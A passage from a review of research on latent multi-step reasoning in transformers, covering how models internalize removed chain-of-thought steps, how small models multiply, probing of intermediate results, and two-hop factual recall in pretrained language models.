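Each deletion suddenly changes what the model has to predict, which can make training collapse. One remedy is to delete a few extra tokens at random. The probability of deleting $o$ extra tokens is proportional to $e^{-4o}$, so about 98% of examples follow the schedule exactly and the rest expose the model to later stages early. Another is to reset the optimizer after each deletion, because its running estimates are based on the old loss. In tests on seven-digit numbers, accuracy never fully recovered when either measure was left out, or when 16 tokens were deleted per pass. Even the full method is unstable. Of two nine-digit runs that differed only in random seed, one succeeded and one failed.

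Deleting tokens from the right also worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because the model can spread the early steps over all the positions in the question, but the last steps depend on earlier ones and have only a few positions left.

The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 Small on products of two numbers of equal length.

| Digits in each number | Tokens in the written steps | Steps written out | Steps removed | No steps in training |
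|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 100% | 100% | 29% |
| 5 | 74 | 100% | 95% | 1% |
| 7 | 148 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 9 | 246 | 100% | 99% | 0% |

At nine digits, the model that has internalized its steps answers about 11 times as fast as the one that writes them. At 11 digits, GPT-2 Small could no longer drop all the steps, but a version that still wrote some of them was over 70% accurate and four times as fast as the one that wrote them all.

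The gains on GSM8K are smaller. All four models in this table were also pretrained and then fine-tuned.

| Model | Steps written out | Steps removed | No steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 35% | 17% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 31% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 51% | 38% |

Phi-3 performs best of the four models when it writes out its steps, but it gets almost no benefit from having learned them when it no longer writes them.

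A gradual schedule may not always be necessary. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to add a series of numbers modulo *n*, with the running totals as written steps. Training on a mixture of examples with all, some or none of the steps could produce a single model that could either write out every step or answer directly. Each example specified the output length. Mixing easy and hard examples had mostly failed for Yao and colleagues' four-hop questions, so the need for a gradual schedule may depend on the task.

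### What direct training fails to learn

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined how such a model works internally. They trained two transformers, each with two layers and four attention heads per layer, to multiply four-digit numbers. One learned from written steps that were gradually removed, and the other from questions and answers alone. They call the second method "standard fine-tuning", but both models started from random weights.

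The internalized model got every test product right, while the directly trained model got about 1% right, even though it predicted around 81% of individual digits correctly. A directly trained model with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

To see what makes the task hard, write the digits of the two numbers as $a_i$ and $b_j$, starting from the units. Each digit $c_k$ of the product comes from a column sum $s_k$ and a carry $r_{k-1}$ from the column before:

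$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad \hat c_k = s_k + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat c_k / 10 \rfloor.$$

For 12 × 34, this gives 408:

| Column | Products | Column sum | Sum with carry | Digit | Carry to the next column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 2 × 3 and 1 × 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

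The hundreds digit would be 3 without the carry, so it depends on the products in the tens column as well as those in its own column. In a longer problem, a digit near the middle depends on many pairs of digits scattered across the input. Bai and colleagues call this a long-range dependency.

The directly trained model quickly learns the two lowest digits of the product and the highest one. It then learns the third-lowest digit but never learns the four remaining middle digits. Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on the scores for each output digit to check which input digits each model uses. The internalized model showed the dependencies that multiplication requires, while the directly trained model lacked many of those leading to the middle digits. Linear probes also predicted the sum with carry, $\hat c_k$, much more accurately from the internalized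 model than from the directly trained one.

Direct training can sometimes work despite these failures. In Deng and colleagues' 2023 experiments, a pretrained GPT-2 Medium reached 76% accuracy on four-digit multiplication without training on any written steps. It had ten times as many training examples as Bai and colleagues' models.

### Where the internalized model keeps its products

In the first layer, each attention head attends to a pair of digits, one from each number, and different positions handle different pairs. The resulting vectors stay at those positions. When the model outputs a digit of the answer, the second layer attends to the positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit. Bai and colleagues describe this as caching and retrieving partial products.

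In 12 × 34, for instance, such a model could keep the pair (2, 3) at one position and (1, 4) at another. To output the tens digit, it would retrieve both pairs and add their products, 6 and 4. It would retrieve them again for the hundreds digit, because the 0 it just wrote doesn't show whether there was a carry.

Bai and colleagues trace a real case for the third-lowest digit in a four-digit multiplication problem. This digit depends on $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, as well as products from lower columns. The second layer attends to the positions of $b_0$ and $b_2$, among others. In the first layer, the position of $b_0$ attends to $a_2$ and $b_0$, while two heads at the position of $b_2$ attend to the other two pairs, $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_0$ with $b_2$.

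This procedure differs from the one the model learned to write. In its written steps, the model multiplied the whole first number by one digit of the second at a time, as in 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, and kept a running total. Internally, it seems to work with individual pairs of digits and group them by column. Removing the steps therefore appears to have produced a new method that suits a two-layer model.

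The attention maps show where information could travel, but not what each stored vector contributes to the answer. Patching the vector at $b_2$ with one from another problem would be a stronger test.

Attention also can't do all the multiplication. A head that divides its attention between two digits outputs a weighted sum of their vectors, $\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha)B_j$. With ten possible values for each digit, the set of possible outputs, called a Minkowski sum, has up to 100 points, arranged as ten small copies of one shape whose centres form a larger copy of that shape. Each point identifies a pair of digits, but a feed-forward block presumably has to turn the pair into a product.

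The shape itself comes from the way the model represents digits. In the final layer, the ten digits form the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, sit at matching corners. Waves that repeat every ten, five or two digits produce this arrangement:

$$1,\quad \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\quad \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\quad \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{5},\quad \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{5},\quad (-1)^n.$$

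These six components explain 99% of the variation in the typical final-layer vector and 84% in the token embeddings. The 84% figure is weaker evidence of a pattern than it seems, because six such components would explain about 56% of the variation in ten random numbers. Bai and colleagues found no obvious pattern of this kind in the direct model.

### Teaching the running sums directly

Bai and colleagues then tried to repair direct training without any written steps. They attached a linear predictor to the outputs of two second-layer attention heads and trained it to give the sum with carry for each column, which would be 8, 10 and 4 for 12 × 34. The total loss adds the predictor's squared error to the usual loss:

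$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\big(z_k^{h} - \hat c_k\big)^2,$$

where $z_k^h$ is the prediction from head $h$ for column $k$.

With this addition, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy. It learned the digits from the two ends inwards, finishing with $c_5$. Its attention patterns resemble those of the internalized model, although one head also attends to all the necessary digits at once.

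The result is good evidence that two layers are enough for the task and that direct training fails to find a solution. It also suggests that the written steps don't have to be removed gradually. Both successful models received information about intermediate results during training, one as text and the other as numerical targets. But using numerical targets requires the researcher to know which intermediate values will help, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their choice is specific to multiplication.

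### Is the long-range dependency a product of the layout?

Wei argued in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (March 2026) that this diagnosis is wrong. In Wei's view, multiplication has long-range dependencies only because researchers write the numbers as a one-dimensional sequence and process them with a transformer.

Wei instead puts the products of all pairs of digits in a two-dimensional grid. For 12 × 34, the grid would contain 8, 6, 4 and 3, with the 6 and 4, which both count tens, on the same diagonal. Wei's experiments use only binary numbers, so each product is 0 or 1. At every step, values move one cell along their diagonal towards the first column, where carries pass from each cell to the next. Each step uses only information from a cell and its immediate neighbours.

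A neural cellular automaton, which repeatedly applies one small learned rule to every cell, learned this process with 321 parameters. Wei trained it from scratch on numbers of two to six bits, and it got every test product right at lengths up to 4,096 bits, about 683 times the longest in training.

This result is compatible with Bai and colleagues' explanation, which concerns two-layer transformers trained on digits in a row. The highest digits of a product still depend on digits throughout both numbers. The automaton carries that information across the grid in many short moves, about 4,100 for 4,096-bit numbers, and Wei doesn't count this as a long-range dependency. A two-layer transformer can't make such a sequence of moves for each output digit, so it has to collect distant information through attention.

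Wei's set-up also makes the task much easier for the network. The grid already contains every product, so the network never has to select and multiply pairs of digits, a step that Bai and colleagues trace to their model's first layer. Wei also trains the automaton on the correct next state of the grid from random points in the calculation, which is more detailed intermediate supervision than either of Bai and colleagues' successful models received.

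Wei also trained three transformers from scratch on the grid. They learned to predict single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat those steps on larger grids. Wei attributes the failure to attention patterns that change with the size of the grid, and argues that the layout and the architecture have to match.

Wei is therefore asking a different question from Bai and colleagues, who study why a transformer doesn't learn multiplication from four-digit strings and how intermediate supervision helps. Wei wants to know which representation and type of network make multiplication simple at any length. Bai and colleagues' positive results require only that transformers have enough capacity for multiplication at a fixed length, which Wei accepts.

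### Probing Mistral for the missing steps

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, looked for intermediate results in a much larger internalized model, the Mistral 7B that Deng and colleagues had fine-tuned on GSM8K. Yu compared it with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a pretrained model that had no such training and was only prompted to answer without writing steps.

The problems are chains of addition and subtraction, such as "E = 8; D = E − 5; C = D + 2; B = C + 5; A = B − 1", followed by a question about the value of A. Yu counts the given value of E as the first step, so this is a five-step problem with four calculations. For each layer and each step, Yu uses a linear probe to predict the step's value from the last token of the prompt. All values lie between 0 and 19, so guessing would score 5%.

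In Mistral, the values become readable in order, each in higher layers than the one before. Probe accuracy for the second step starts to rise sharply at layer 20 of 32 in a three-step problem, but only at layer 23 in a four-step problem. In five-step problems, the fourth and fifth values never become readable, and Yu concludes that the model runs out of layers.

Probes detected the first and last values in Qwen but little trace of the ones in between, especially in longer problems. Qwen still answered far more accurately than the other model. Yu also tested both models on the same equations in reverse order and with every value divided by ten.

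| Model | Steps | Original | Reversed | Divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, internalized | 3 | 78.2% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| Mistral, internalized | 4 | 31.9% | 4.7% | 15.2% |
| Mistral, internalized | 5 | 4.8% | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen, prompted | 3 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen, prompted | 4 | 83.2% | 41.9% | 80.5% |
| Qwen, prompted | 5 | 65.2% | 14.9% | 59.1% |

Qwen models that wrote out their steps scored close to 100% on every version.

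The Mistral result is fairly good evidence of a staged process at one position, because each step's value was drawn independently, so a probe couldn't infer it from the previous one. But Yu did not patch these values to check that later layers use them. The process is also fragile. The probes could recover only the given value when the equations were in reverse order, and Lin and colleagues' small models similarly failed when the premises were shuffled.

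Yu suggests that Qwen relies on experience instead of working step by step. The probes can't establish this because they examine only the last token. Lin and colleagues' ordered model computed each result at the end of its own line, where a last-token probe could also miss it. That method needs the lines in order of calculation, so Qwen's large drop on reversed problems would fit it. Yu's earlier abstract, titled *LLMs do not think step by step in implicit reasoning*, reported only the negative finding, which is the less secure of the two.

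### Successive layers or successive positions

The Mistral model trained to internalize its steps seems to place them in successive layers, while Bai and colleagues' model spreads products over many positions and collects them in its second layer. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and the written steps for nine-digit numbers take 246 tokens, so it can't give each token its own layer.

In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a simplified four-layer transformer from scratch on parity, which here means multiplying 16 secretly chosen inputs out of 30, each either 1 or −1. The written steps formed a tree that multiplied the inputs in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. Training replaced one level of the tree at a time with blank tokens, and the model reached 100% accuracy with all the steps blank. Each layer computed all the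 products in one level, each at a separate position, so four layers were enough for 15 multiplications.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the number of examples this training needs grows only polynomially with the input length. Without intermediate supervision, a broad class of gradient-based methods cannot learn the task from so few examples. But they fixed in advance which positions each layer could update and restricted attention to lower levels of the tree. Their experiment therefore shows that a model can learn this arrangement, but not that an ordinary transformer would learn it without those restrictions.

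A model can also solve parity without any of the tree's intermediate results. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn to solve the same kind of problem, on inputs of 0 and 1, without written steps. Its attention learns to add up the relevant inputs, and a fixed function then gives 0 for an even total and 1 for an odd one, so the finished model doesn't compute the partial results it first learned to write.

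In experiments on modular addition by Tsilivis and colleagues, four-layer models often learned to add 15, 20 or 25 numbers without writing the running totals, and even one-layer models sometimes succeeded. With roughly the same number of parameters, wider models succeeded more often than deeper ones. Models with 25 layers did poorly on 25 additions, although they had a layer for each step.

Tsilivis and colleagues take this as evidence that the steps spread across the width of the network. But success rates don't measure where a computation happens, and narrow 25-layer models may be harder to train. The one-layer successes are stronger evidence, because a one-layer model can't perform 25 additions in successive layers. But it can still add all the numbers together and take the remainder, as in the plain sums that Lin and colleagues' models learned.

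Models internalized addition modulo 14, 15 or 16 more reliably than modulo 11 or 13. A network can work out a remainder modulo 15 from separate remainders modulo 3 and 5, but a prime such as 13 can't be split this way. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that problems that can be split this way need a smaller network, and conjecture that this makes them easier to internalize.

### Beyond the trained length

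There is little direct evidence on whether internalized models can solve problems longer than those they trained on. The high multiplication scores don't show that they can, because Deng and colleagues and Bai and colleagues test each model on numbers with as many digits as those it trained on. Mistral's fall from 78.2% to 4.8% between three and five steps may reflect difficulty with longer problems, but Yu's equations also look quite different from the word problems it trained on.

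Removing the written steps also means the model must again compute the answer within a fixed number of layers. But even models that write their steps often fail on longer problems. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes the evidence on transformers in reasoning tasks as mixed. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), transformers scored close to chance on sequences twice as long as any in training, with or without written steps. Internalizing the steps can't preserve an ability to solve longer problems if the original model lacked it.

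Tsilivis and colleagues found that models trained to drop their written steps can fail even on sequences of the length they were trained on. Their out-of-distribution test kept the number of additions the same but made some totals more likely than others. Models that wrote their steps did almost as well on these sequences as on ordinary ones. As training removed the steps, out-of-distribution accuracy gradually fell, even in runs where in-distribution accuracy ended near 100%. More layers helped with addition modulo 2 but not modulo 3 or 5. The researchers suspect that a shallow model has to combine many numbers at once and doesn't learn to do so reliably from uniformly random examples.

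Longer problems can also be too hard to internalize at all. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) applies stepwise removal to a model with 1.6 million parameters that plans paths through graphs. The model plans perfectly up to a depth of six with two branches, but its accuracy collapses on deeper or more widely branching graphs. The paper attributes the collapse to the small model's limited capacity, since the written steps had already shown it what to learn.

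## How far the findings hold for pretrained language models

The experiments on small models suggest three predictions for language models pretrained on ordinary text. On a two-hop question, the bridge entity should appear in lower layers than the answer. A fact that appeared only on its own in training should work as the first hop but not as the second. In arithmetic, accuracy should fall when the model can't skip the intermediate results. Researchers have tested versions of each prediction, but a correct answer is harder to interpret in pretrained models because nobody knows exactly what their training data contained.

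### Bridge first, answer later

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the bridge entity in six pretrained models. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude queries that a model can answer without the first hop, they removed either the song or the words "performer of", and dropped the query if the model still answered Yoko Ono.

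Biran and colleagues read the model's vectors with Patchscopes, which inserts a vector from the query into a second prompt that leads the model to describe the entity the vector represents. Because the model writes the description in ordinary text, the method can recover a name several tokens long, such as "John Lennon". For queries that the model answered correctly, the table shows how often they recovered the bridge at the end of "Imagine" and the answer at the end of the query, and the average layer where each first appeared.

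| Model | Layers | Bridge found | Average layer | Answer found | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 8.9 | 73% | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 5.4 | 80% | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 5.0 | 77% | 13.5 |

The bridge comes first in every model, as in the circuit Wang and colleagues found. Biran and colleagues also found signs of information passing from the song to the last token in 78 to 97% of these queries, mostly in the middle layers. In one test, they blocked attention between the two positions across seven layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed.

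These results support a staged process, but less firmly than the patching in small models does. The averages include only queries where the method found the entity, so the two averages for a model come from partly different queries. In LLaMA 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the two averages are fewer than four layers apart. Blocking attention shows that the last token depends on information from the position of "Imagine", but that information could be about the song itself rather than John Lennon.

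"Hopping Too Late" proposes that a model can fail because it identifies the bridge entity, here John Lennon, so late that the remaining layers may no longer contain the fact about his wife. Biran and colleagues tested this on queries that the model got wrong even though it could answer each hop separately. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge first appeared at layer 11.9 on average in these cases, compared with 8.9 when the model answered correctly. However, LLaMA 2 7B showed almost no difference, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

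In their other test, back-patching, they save a vector from a higher layer, run the same query again, and insert the vector at the same position in a lower layer. The model then continues as normal. This resembles a second pass through a looped transformer, because layers that have already run can now process the bridge entity.

Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failed queries, depending on the model and position, with the highest figure from Pythia 6.9B. LLaMA 3 8B reached 39% at the song and 47% at the last token. But Biran and colleagues counted a query as corrected if *any* pair of layers gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, so each query gets hundreds of attempts, and some may succeed by chance. They say that back-patching is not yet a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

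The back-patching result fits the missing-copy explanation but doesn't rule out others, because back-patching also gives the model more layers of computation and may put the bridge in a form the model can use more easily.

### When the answer appears before the bridge

The order in which the bridge entity and the answer become readable can change on longer questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that studied automata) applied Patchscopes to real questions with two, three and four hops. It used questions for which the model answered both the whole question and each separate hop correctly. The table gives the average layers at which the first bridge entity became readable at the starting entity and the answer became readable at the last token.

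| Hops | First bridge, Llama 3 8B | Answer, Llama 3 8B | First bridge, GPT-J 6B | Answer, GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

On two-hop questions, both models show the usual order, in which the bridge entity becomes readable at an earlier layer than the answer. On four-hop questions, Llama 3's answer becomes readable before the first bridge entity, which could not happen if the model had to work through the chain to find the answer. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and report that it becomes more common as questions get longer.

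The averages for GPT-J are less clear. With three hops, its answer appears just before the second bridge entity (5.05 against 5.24), but with four hops it appears well after the first. Only 42 four-hop questions met the selection criteria for GPT-J, so the four-hop averages are uncertain.

Liu and colleagues propose that a pretrained model recalls several entities at once, with different probabilities. Some recall follows the reasoning chain through the layers, and some happens directly at later tokens, where the preceding words of the question already make certain answers likely. Attention in the upper layers then selects among the candidates. On this view, a staged layer circuit is the most probable of several routes, and two-hop questions make it the most visible.

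An answer read from an early layer could also be little more than a good guess. For example, if a long question ends by asking for a continent, there are only a few possible answers, and the last words alone could be enough to produce the right one at layer 4. Requiring the model to answer every hop correctly doesn't exclude such questions. Biran and colleagues' filter, which removes part of the query, is better suited to excluding them.

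To test whether the early recall influences the answer, Liu and colleagues replaced individual states with states from a run with noise added to the starting entity. In GPT-J, changing the lower-layer states at the last few tokens had a larger effect than changing those at the starting entity, especially on longer questions. In Llama 3, it had a much smaller effect. So Llama 3, which shows the clearest inversion, seems to depend less on the states where the early answer appears. It may well have a candidate answer early on and still determine its final answer through the bridge entities.

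Yao and colleagues saw no such inversion in their small models, where each person along a four-hop chain mattered in turn. Their facts were random, so a question's wording gave no hint of the answer apart from the chain itself. Ordinary text contains many such hints, and a model trained on it can predict better by using them.

### Two routes to the same kind of answer

Even in two-hop tasks, the bridge entity is not always present. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) compared 18 two-step tasks, including finding the birth year of a film's director, translating the opposite of a word into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. They showed the model ten examples of a task, gave it a new input and used the logit lens to follow the intermediate result through the layers.

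Llama 3 3B showed a clear intermediate result on some tasks but not others. When the model translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the logit lens showed the opposite in English first, but when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the lens showed no sign of the director. Patterns also differed between two nearly identical arithmetic tasks, one adding 10 and then doubling, the other adding 100 and then doubling. Across all examples, 82% had either a strong intermediate signal or almost none.

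The presence of the intermediate result was only weakly related to accuracy. It was much more closely related to how the model represents the task's inputs and outputs. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single shift that would turn the input's embedding into the answer's output vector. The better such a shift worked, the weaker the signal of the intermediate result was, with an r² of 0.65 across the 12 tasks that had enough correct answers. Four other models gave similar results.

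This suggests that the model can go straight from a film to its director's birth year if the two are already related in a simple way. The film's title may be associated with a period, which narrows down when the director was born. The fit also uses only the first token of each answer, which for a year may be just the opening digits. So the model may be using a learned regularity, without having memorized a list of films and years.

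The model could also be storing the director in a format that the logit lens does not detect. When trained without atomic facts, Ye and colleagues' small model used bridge entities that the lens could not detect. Khandelwal and Pavlick partly address this by repeating the analysis with a version of Patchscopes and by intervening on the intermediate results. Both tests support the same division.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced in 2025 how internal features contribute to the output of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found both real two-hop circuits and shortcuts, according to the updated version of *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024). This finding is a stronger reason than any single negative result to doubt that a pretrained model has one method for two-hop questions.

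Whichever route a model uses, it often fails to combine facts it knows. Khandelwal and Pavlick took the examples where a model got both steps right separately and measured how often it failed on the combination. This failure rate fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, but didn't fall between 70 and 405 billion parameters. Models trained to write out their reasoning did better, with a rate of 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

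### New facts learned separately

Researchers can't control which facts a pretrained model has seen together, but they can teach it new ones. Balesni and colleagues invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on all the individual facts, each in 30 wordings. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question of where the first person's spouse was born, answered both with and without written steps. They then tested the models on the two-hop question for the other 243 pairs.

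All four models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy was no better than chance. In the two open models, the right answer was hardly more probable than an answer taken from a different question.

Wang and colleagues' small models also scored zero on OO queries, but Balesni and colleagues' test is harder. It has 450 two-hop facts built from 900 single ones, so φ is 0.5, while the lowest ratio Wang and colleagues tried was 3.6. Each person also belongs to just one chain, so nobody in the test appears in a combined training example, as with the never-combined group in Karmim and colleagues' biographies. The failure could therefore come from either hop, or the models may never have learned a general way to combine new facts. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio may have been too low for the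 models to learn one.

Balesni and colleagues also tested whether the model failed at two-hop questions because it stored the facts in the wrong order. If facts end up in random layers, the first fact should be below the second about half the time, so a model limited only by storage order should score around 50%. They forced the right order in Llama 3 by training only layers 0 to 12 on the spouse facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplace facts. They then trained all the layers on the two-hop questions and repeated the cycle. Performance on the test questions stayed close to chance.

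This counts against the simplest version of the missing-copy explanation, in which a fact only has to be in a high enough layer. The layer-by-layer training also damaged the models' recall of single facts, so it isn't a perfectly clean test. But Fu and colleagues found a similar problem in a small model. Their looped transformer had every fact it needed and still failed until they made the vector for the bridge entity more like the embedding of its token. Balesni and colleagues suggest the same kind of mismatch. Their models learned to produce "Hay" as an output and to read "Hay" as an input, but the two-hop question required them to use an internal vector for Hay.

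Another intervention suggests that these models may go wrong even earlier. Balesni and colleagues added a training target that pushed the layer-10 vector at the end of a phrase like "Russ's spouse" towards the bridge entity. The models learned this for the training questions but not the test questions. In Wang and colleagues' small model, by contrast, the bridge entity was readable even on OOD queries, and only the second lookup failed. Both kinds of model score zero, but probably for different reasons.

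### New facts combined with old ones

Llama 3 did much better when only one of the facts was new. Balesni and colleagues taught it made-up facts about fictional people, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", and then asked questions that combined these with facts it already knew, such as who created her favourite language. They used 17 sets of new facts and 63 kinds of question. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. Without written steps, it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, which was clearly above chance.

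The model couldn't have read about a fictional person's favourite language during pretraining, so these answers are strong evidence that a pretrained model can combine two facts it learned separately. The rate is still low, since the model would have scored about 65% if it had always combined the facts it could recall.

Balesni and colleagues call the contrast with two new facts surprising, but results from small models suggest an explanation. In this test, the new fact is always the first hop and the old fact the second. When small models had seen a fact only on its own, they eventually learned to use it as the first hop (the OI split) but not as the second (IO). The same asymmetry appeared when He and colleagues taught new facts to looped models. A pretrained model has probably seen facts about Scala in many contexts, so the layers that perform the second lookup may already store them.

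Reversing the roles, so that an old fact leads to an entity that has a new fact, would test this. For example, one could teach the model that the creator of Scala has a fictional pet called Bramble, then ask for the pet's name without naming the creator. If the small models are a good guide, the model should usually fail, even though one fact is still old. Balesni and colleagues' conclusion that one natural fact is enough goes beyond their experiment, in which they tested only one arrangement.

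Llama 3 also succeeded when both new facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. In the same-document case, the model may not use a bridge entity, because if Russ, Hay and Showing always appear together, it can learn to predict Showing directly from Russ. When the facts are in the prompt, attention can find both, so the model doesn't need to have either stored in a particular layer. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing model had the same advantage.

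Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that pretrained models tend to guess at random when the prompt contains distracting premises. A three-layer transformer they trained on an artificial version of the task also guessed at random for a long time, then suddenly reached 100% accuracy. Their experiments on larger models suggest that the small model's mechanisms carry over. Of these studies, this one makes the most direct claim of a shared mechanism, but its task uses facts given in the prompt, so it provides little evidence about facts that a model has to recall from its weights.

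### Raising the ratio with real facts

2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia, also has a low ratio of inferred to atomic facts, about one to two, as Balesni and colleagues' test does. *Grokking in the Wild* raised this ratio by having a language model generate extra facts and questions, some of them factually wrong. For questions that chain two facts together, this increased the atomic facts from 200 to 800 and the inferred facts from 100 to 5,000, for a ratio of 6.25. For questions that compare two places, the ratio rose to 8.

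Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci then trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model from scratch on these facts, so the experiment tests whether grokking works with real relations and names, not what happens in a pretrained model. The table gives the accuracy with the extra data and the OOD accuracy of a small GPT-2 without it.

| Task | ID, with extra data | OOD, with extra data | OOD, without |
|---|---|---|---|
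| Comparison | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Composition | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The paper's headline accuracy of up to 95 to 100% on 2WikiMultiHopQA holds for comparison, but the model almost completely fails at out-of-distribution (OOD) composition under the paper's formal definition. That definition requires that the atomic facts never appear in any training example that combines facts. A later description requires only new combinations, which would also fit an in-distribution test.

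Wang and colleagues, using random facts, found the same contrast between the two tasks. The match makes it less likely that their result came from a peculiarity of random data. It also shows that raising the ratio helps a standard transformer with facts it has practised combining, but does little for the second hop on other facts. Zhang and colleagues' looped models did use facts from Wikidata5M that they had not practised combining, but also needed a ratio far above that of the original questions.

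Replacing short facts with full Wikipedia paragraphs slowed training and limited the out-of-distribution gains, even on comparisons. Longer text may therefore make these circuits harder to learn, but the paper doesn't examine the model's internal states to find out why.

### Arithmetic without written steps

Lin and colleagues gave their arithmetic problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and told the models to answer immediately. The researchers focused on three-step problems, such as "a = 4 + 14, c = a − 12, s = 6 − c", because four-step problems with subtracted variables were too hard to give useful results. Every result was between 0 and 22, so the models didn't need modular arithmetic.

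GPT-4o solved nearly 100% of the problems in which no variable was subtracted from a number, but only about 30% of those with two subtracted variables. Problem length mattered much less, since GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. The small model trained on shuffled premises showed a similar pattern, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the larger models probably rely on shortcuts too.

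Turning the equations into sentences about numbers of apples gave similar results. The table shows accuracy by the number of subtracted variables.

| Order of premises | GPT-4o, none | One | Two | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order of calculation | 94% | 47% | 28% | 98% | 79% | 35% |
| Reversed | 93% | 33% | 21% | 91% | 67% | 5% |
| Shuffled | 88% | 39% | 15% | 85% | 64% | 20% |

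Reversing the premises lowers Claude's accuracy on the hardest problems from 35% to 5%. Lin and colleagues say that premise order has a relatively small effect, which is true of the easier problems. A model that just chained the numbers together would do equally badly in any order, so some of Claude's correct answers may come from calculating each line in turn, which only works if the lines come in a suitable order. The large drop that Yu found when he reversed equations for Qwen2.5-72B also fits this explanation.

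These tests only measure answers, so they can't establish which method the models use. Problems with more subtracted variables might be harder to calculate whatever the method. The small ordered model's accuracy hardly changed with the number of subtracted variables, which shows that such problems don't have to be harder, but nobody knows whether GPT-4o has a similar circuit.

Pretraining can also lead to a different result from the same arithmetic data. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the shuffled problems. On five-step problems with four subtracted variables, it got 40% right with the lines in order of calculation, 69% with them reversed and 61% with them in random order. The GPT-2 trained from scratch got 2 to 3%. Lin and colleagues stress that the larger model still performs poorly on subtracted variables, but chaining the numbers can't explain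 scores this high. Because the larger model does best with the lines reversed, it probably doesn't compute each result at the end of its line, as the small ordered model did.

Lin and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which argues that language models solve arithmetic with "a bag of heuristics". Evidence that a model uses heuristics within one calculation doesn't settle whether it does several calculations in order, as a staged layer circuit would. A model might work out 18 − 12 by combining many rough rules and still use the resulting 6 in higher layers to calculate the next line. A model with an exact method for each operation could also skip the intermediate results altogether.

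### Newer models and the problem of shortcuts

The versions of GPT-4o and Claude in Lin and colleagues' test are from 2024, and later models can do considerably more without written steps. In a post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt tested models on questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" To answer this two-hop question, a model has to find that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, beating the newer Opus 4.5.

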